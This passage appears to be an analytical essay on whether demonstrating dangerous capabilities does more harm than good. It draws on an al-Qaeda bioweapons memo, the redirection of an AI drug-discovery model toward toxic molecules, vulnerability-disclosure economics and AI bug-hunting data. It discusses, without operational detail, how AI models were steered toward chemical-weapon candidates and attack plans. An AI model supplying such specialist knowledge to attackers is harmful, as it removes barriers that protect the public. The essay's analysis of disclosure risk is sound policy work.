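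The memo does not show that Western warnings created al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced that interest to a Japanese cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, describes a longstanding ambition and reports that al-Qaeda paid $1.5 million for uranium in the 1990s. The warnings may have steered an organisation that already wanted weapons of mass destruction towards biological ones. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, write that American concern prompted al-Qaeda to start its biological programme, but the memo alone cannot support that stronger claim.

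The programme also failed, because al-Qaeda had the idea but lacked the materials and skill to carry it out. It began with a budget of no more than $4,000, and the microbiologist al-Qaeda recruited could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000, and al-Qaeda abandoned its laboratory after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001.

In the memo, al-Zawahiri called finding a specialist the "fastest, safest, and cheapest way" to proceed. An AI system that could supply some of that specialist's knowledge would have removed part of the obstacle. Lewis and colleagues argue more generally that information is especially hazardous when it can substitute for something attackers lack.

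Evidence like the memo is rare. Attackers have little reason to record where they got an idea, and the memo became public only because a journalist bought two computers in Kabul that a seller said had come from an al-Qaeda office. A demonstration could therefore inspire an attack without anyone discovering the link.

### The toxic-compound paper

The 2022 paper *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* raised the same problem. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, used AI to design drugs, which normally meant avoiding toxic molecules. For a security conference in Switzerland, its researchers directed a model towards toxic molecules instead. In under six hours, the model produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. The paper describes the work as a thought experiment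 that "evolved into a computational proof".

The researchers made none of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, concludes that the paper showed how easily someone could redirect such a model but did not show that the new structures were toxic. The paper withheld the operational details but published the idea, and news coverage drew more attention to it.

In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and added that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. An attacker who can't make a known agent gains little from a list of new ones. This objection also weakens the case against publishing, because if few people could use the idea, releasing it did little harm.

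The benefit is harder to judge. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the researchers briefed the White House science office, and one of them hoped the work would be a "useful springboard for policy development". They could have given the briefing without publishing the paper, although officials may take published work more seriously.

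### Weighing harm against benefit

Whether a demonstration does more harm than good depends on how many attackers learn something new, how much it helps them, and how soon a defence can stop them. As a rough calculation:

extra attacks = new attackers × attacks each makes per month × months until a defence works

attacks prevented = attackers who already knew × attacks each makes per month × months by which the demonstration speeds up the defence

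Suppose ten attackers already know about a software flaw, and each uses it successfully twice a month. If the person who finds the flaw says nothing, the software's maker finds and fixes it after six months. If the finder publishes it, 40 more attackers learn about it, but the maker is embarrassed into fixing it within one month. If the finder reports it privately, the maker fixes it in two months.

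| What the finder does | Attackers who know before the repair | Months until the repair | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 10 | 6 | 120 |
| Publishes at once | 50 | 1 | 100 |
| Tells the maker, then publishes after the repair | 10 | 2 | 40 |

Publishing immediately is slightly better than silence here, but it would be worse than silence if it informed more than 50 new attackers. Reporting privately to the maker is by far the best option, as long as the maker acts on the report and users install the fix promptly.

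Voice-cloning scams are different because no company can fix them for everyone. Suppose 1,000 criminals already run such scams, each deceiving two people a month, and a television demonstration gives the idea to ten more. That adds 20 victims a month to the existing 2,000. People can protect themselves, for example by making a habit of hanging up and calling the supposed relative back on a known number. If about 1 per cent of potential victims learn this habit from the programme, the programme prevents as many scams as it causes.

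Viewers may not keep the habit for long. The trials of fake phishing emails suggested that the effect of reminders can wear off within weeks, whereas a criminal with a profitable scam has good reason to continue. If viewers forget after a month and the new criminals carry on for a year, then to break even the programme has to persuade about 12 per cent of potential victims.

The two cases also differ in how much an organiser can leave out. The organiser has to give a software maker the technical details it needs to repair the flaw. Television viewers need only hear how convincing a cloned voice is and learn to call back. Naming the program or showing how to use it would help criminals without protecting anyone.

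Attackers' skill matters as well as their number. Lewis and colleagues argue that when the threat comes from a few sophisticated attackers, defenders can often disclose a danger that is easy to discover, because those attackers probably know about it or soon will. Publicity is riskier when there are many unskilled attackers, some of whom would never have thought of it. Unskilled people can carry out cloned-voice scams, so the common defence that "criminals already know this" is weaker for demonstrations of voice cloning.

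Counting attacks is not enough when one of them could kill millions. Lewis and colleagues discuss a 2001 paper about an altered mouse virus that killed vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone could apply the same idea to smallpox. Its defenders replied that the paper had exposed the limits of relying on a vaccine and prompted work on drugs. Both sides had a point, but the benefits of publishing have to be much larger when the worst outcome is a catastrophe and the defence will take years.

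### The evidence from software

Software researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish the flaws they find. Publication seems to speed repairs. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, studied attacks on decoy computers. When a software maker patched a previously undisclosed flaw, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't installed the patch is still exposed. However, these data are more than 20 years old, and both attackers and defenders now work much faster.

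Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find software flaws with AI. By 2 November, its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, according to the company's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to the software's maintainers and knew of patches for 629 of those reported, or about 12 per cent.

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck reports a still lower count, with only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, which may explain some of the gap. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products. The true number of repairs is therefore higher, but even by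 Anthropic's figures, most of the flaws it had reported to maintainers had no known patch.

Repairs are evidently slow when thousands of flaws are reported privately. Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check flaws, report them and write patches. Publicity may get a flaw fixed sooner. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that makers had released fixes for five flaws that one research team had publicly identified, while many of the dozens it had reported privately were still unfixed. But researchers often wait for a patch before they publish, so the fixes may have come before the publicity.

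Keeping a flaw secret also delays attackers for less time than it used to. Between September and November, the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck attributes this to other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were unresolved. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also describes a rising rate of rediscovery. From January 2027, the company will give makers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, and 45 days for other flaws. In terms of the worked example, more attackers already know about the flaw or soon will, so keeping it secret does more harm.

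Attackers have so far used few of the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck attributes 442 publicly catalogued flaws to the company and knows of attacks that used two of them, or 0.45 per cent. VulnCheck puts the share for all recorded flaws at around 1.4 per cent, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). At that rate, attackers would have used about six of the 442. The difference could be chance, and attackers may yet use flaws that became public only recently.

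The overall share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit is low and has stayed level, but the number of recorded flaws has more than doubled in a year, which implies that attackers are exploiting about twice as many as before. This does not prove publication caused the increase, because attackers can also use AI to find flaws and write the code that exploits them.

These counts also cannot measure the idea hazard of announcing that AI can find thousands of serious flaws. An attacker whom the announcement prompted to use AI would probably find different flaws, which VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's discoveries would not include.

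### Safeguards and their price

Every safeguard that keeps information from attackers also keeps it from people who might spot a mistake. Closed demonstrations, such as the congressional briefings, let presenters show more without leaving a copy that someone could re-edit, as happened with the Pakistani child-safety film. But people who attend tell reporters what they saw, so closed demonstrations keep the details secret much better than the general idea, and everyone else has to trust the attendees' account.

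Leaving a model unnamed stops attackers from going straight to the weakest one. This protection is modest when there are only a few popular models to try, and all four that GAO tested produced an attack plan. The drawbacks are considerable, since outsiders can't tell whether the model is out of date, and customers can't avoid a company with poor safeguards.

Removing details can leave a false alarm uncorrected. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who reported in 2013 that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin, which existing antitoxins did not neutralise. The researchers withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment existed, but this also limited how many laboratories could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The danger was smaller than it had seemed, and withholding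 the sequence had made that harder to discover.

Advance notice lets an AI company strengthen its safeguards before the public sees them fail. The company could also block only the requests in the demonstration, then truthfully announce that they no longer work. A firm deadline keeps the company from delaying publication indefinitely, but deadlines are not always kept. In November 2026 Anthropic said that it had not yet published some serious flaws that were past its own 90-day limit, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. Notice also helps little when the demonstration involves an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

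Limited access restricts a dangerous system to people who are supposed to use it for defence. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic now has three tiers of access to its bug-hunting models. People without access cannot test the company's claims or use the models to protect their own software.

Independent reviewers can make up for some of this secrecy. Anthropic pays outside security firms to check its findings, and they judged 94.2 per cent of the 6,376 they reviewed to be real flaws. VulnCheck doubts that figure, partly because the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automated scanner. Those reports had not gone through human review, so the comparison is not quite fair. But the curl reports were public, so outsiders could debate them.

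Demonstrators could also copy the ledger's use of hashes. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the text of the report. Nobody can work out the report from the hash, but changing a single word of the report would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later releases the report, anyone can use the hash to check that the company hasn't altered it, although the hash doesn't show that the finding is correct.

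Someone planning a closed briefing could publish a hash of the model's name, the number of attempts and the full transcripts, then release the material itself once it was safe. Details of a software flaw might be safe to release a month after the patch, but instructions that could help someone make a pathogen might never be. In that case, the public would have to rely on independent specialists who had seen everything and were free to call the demonstration misleading.
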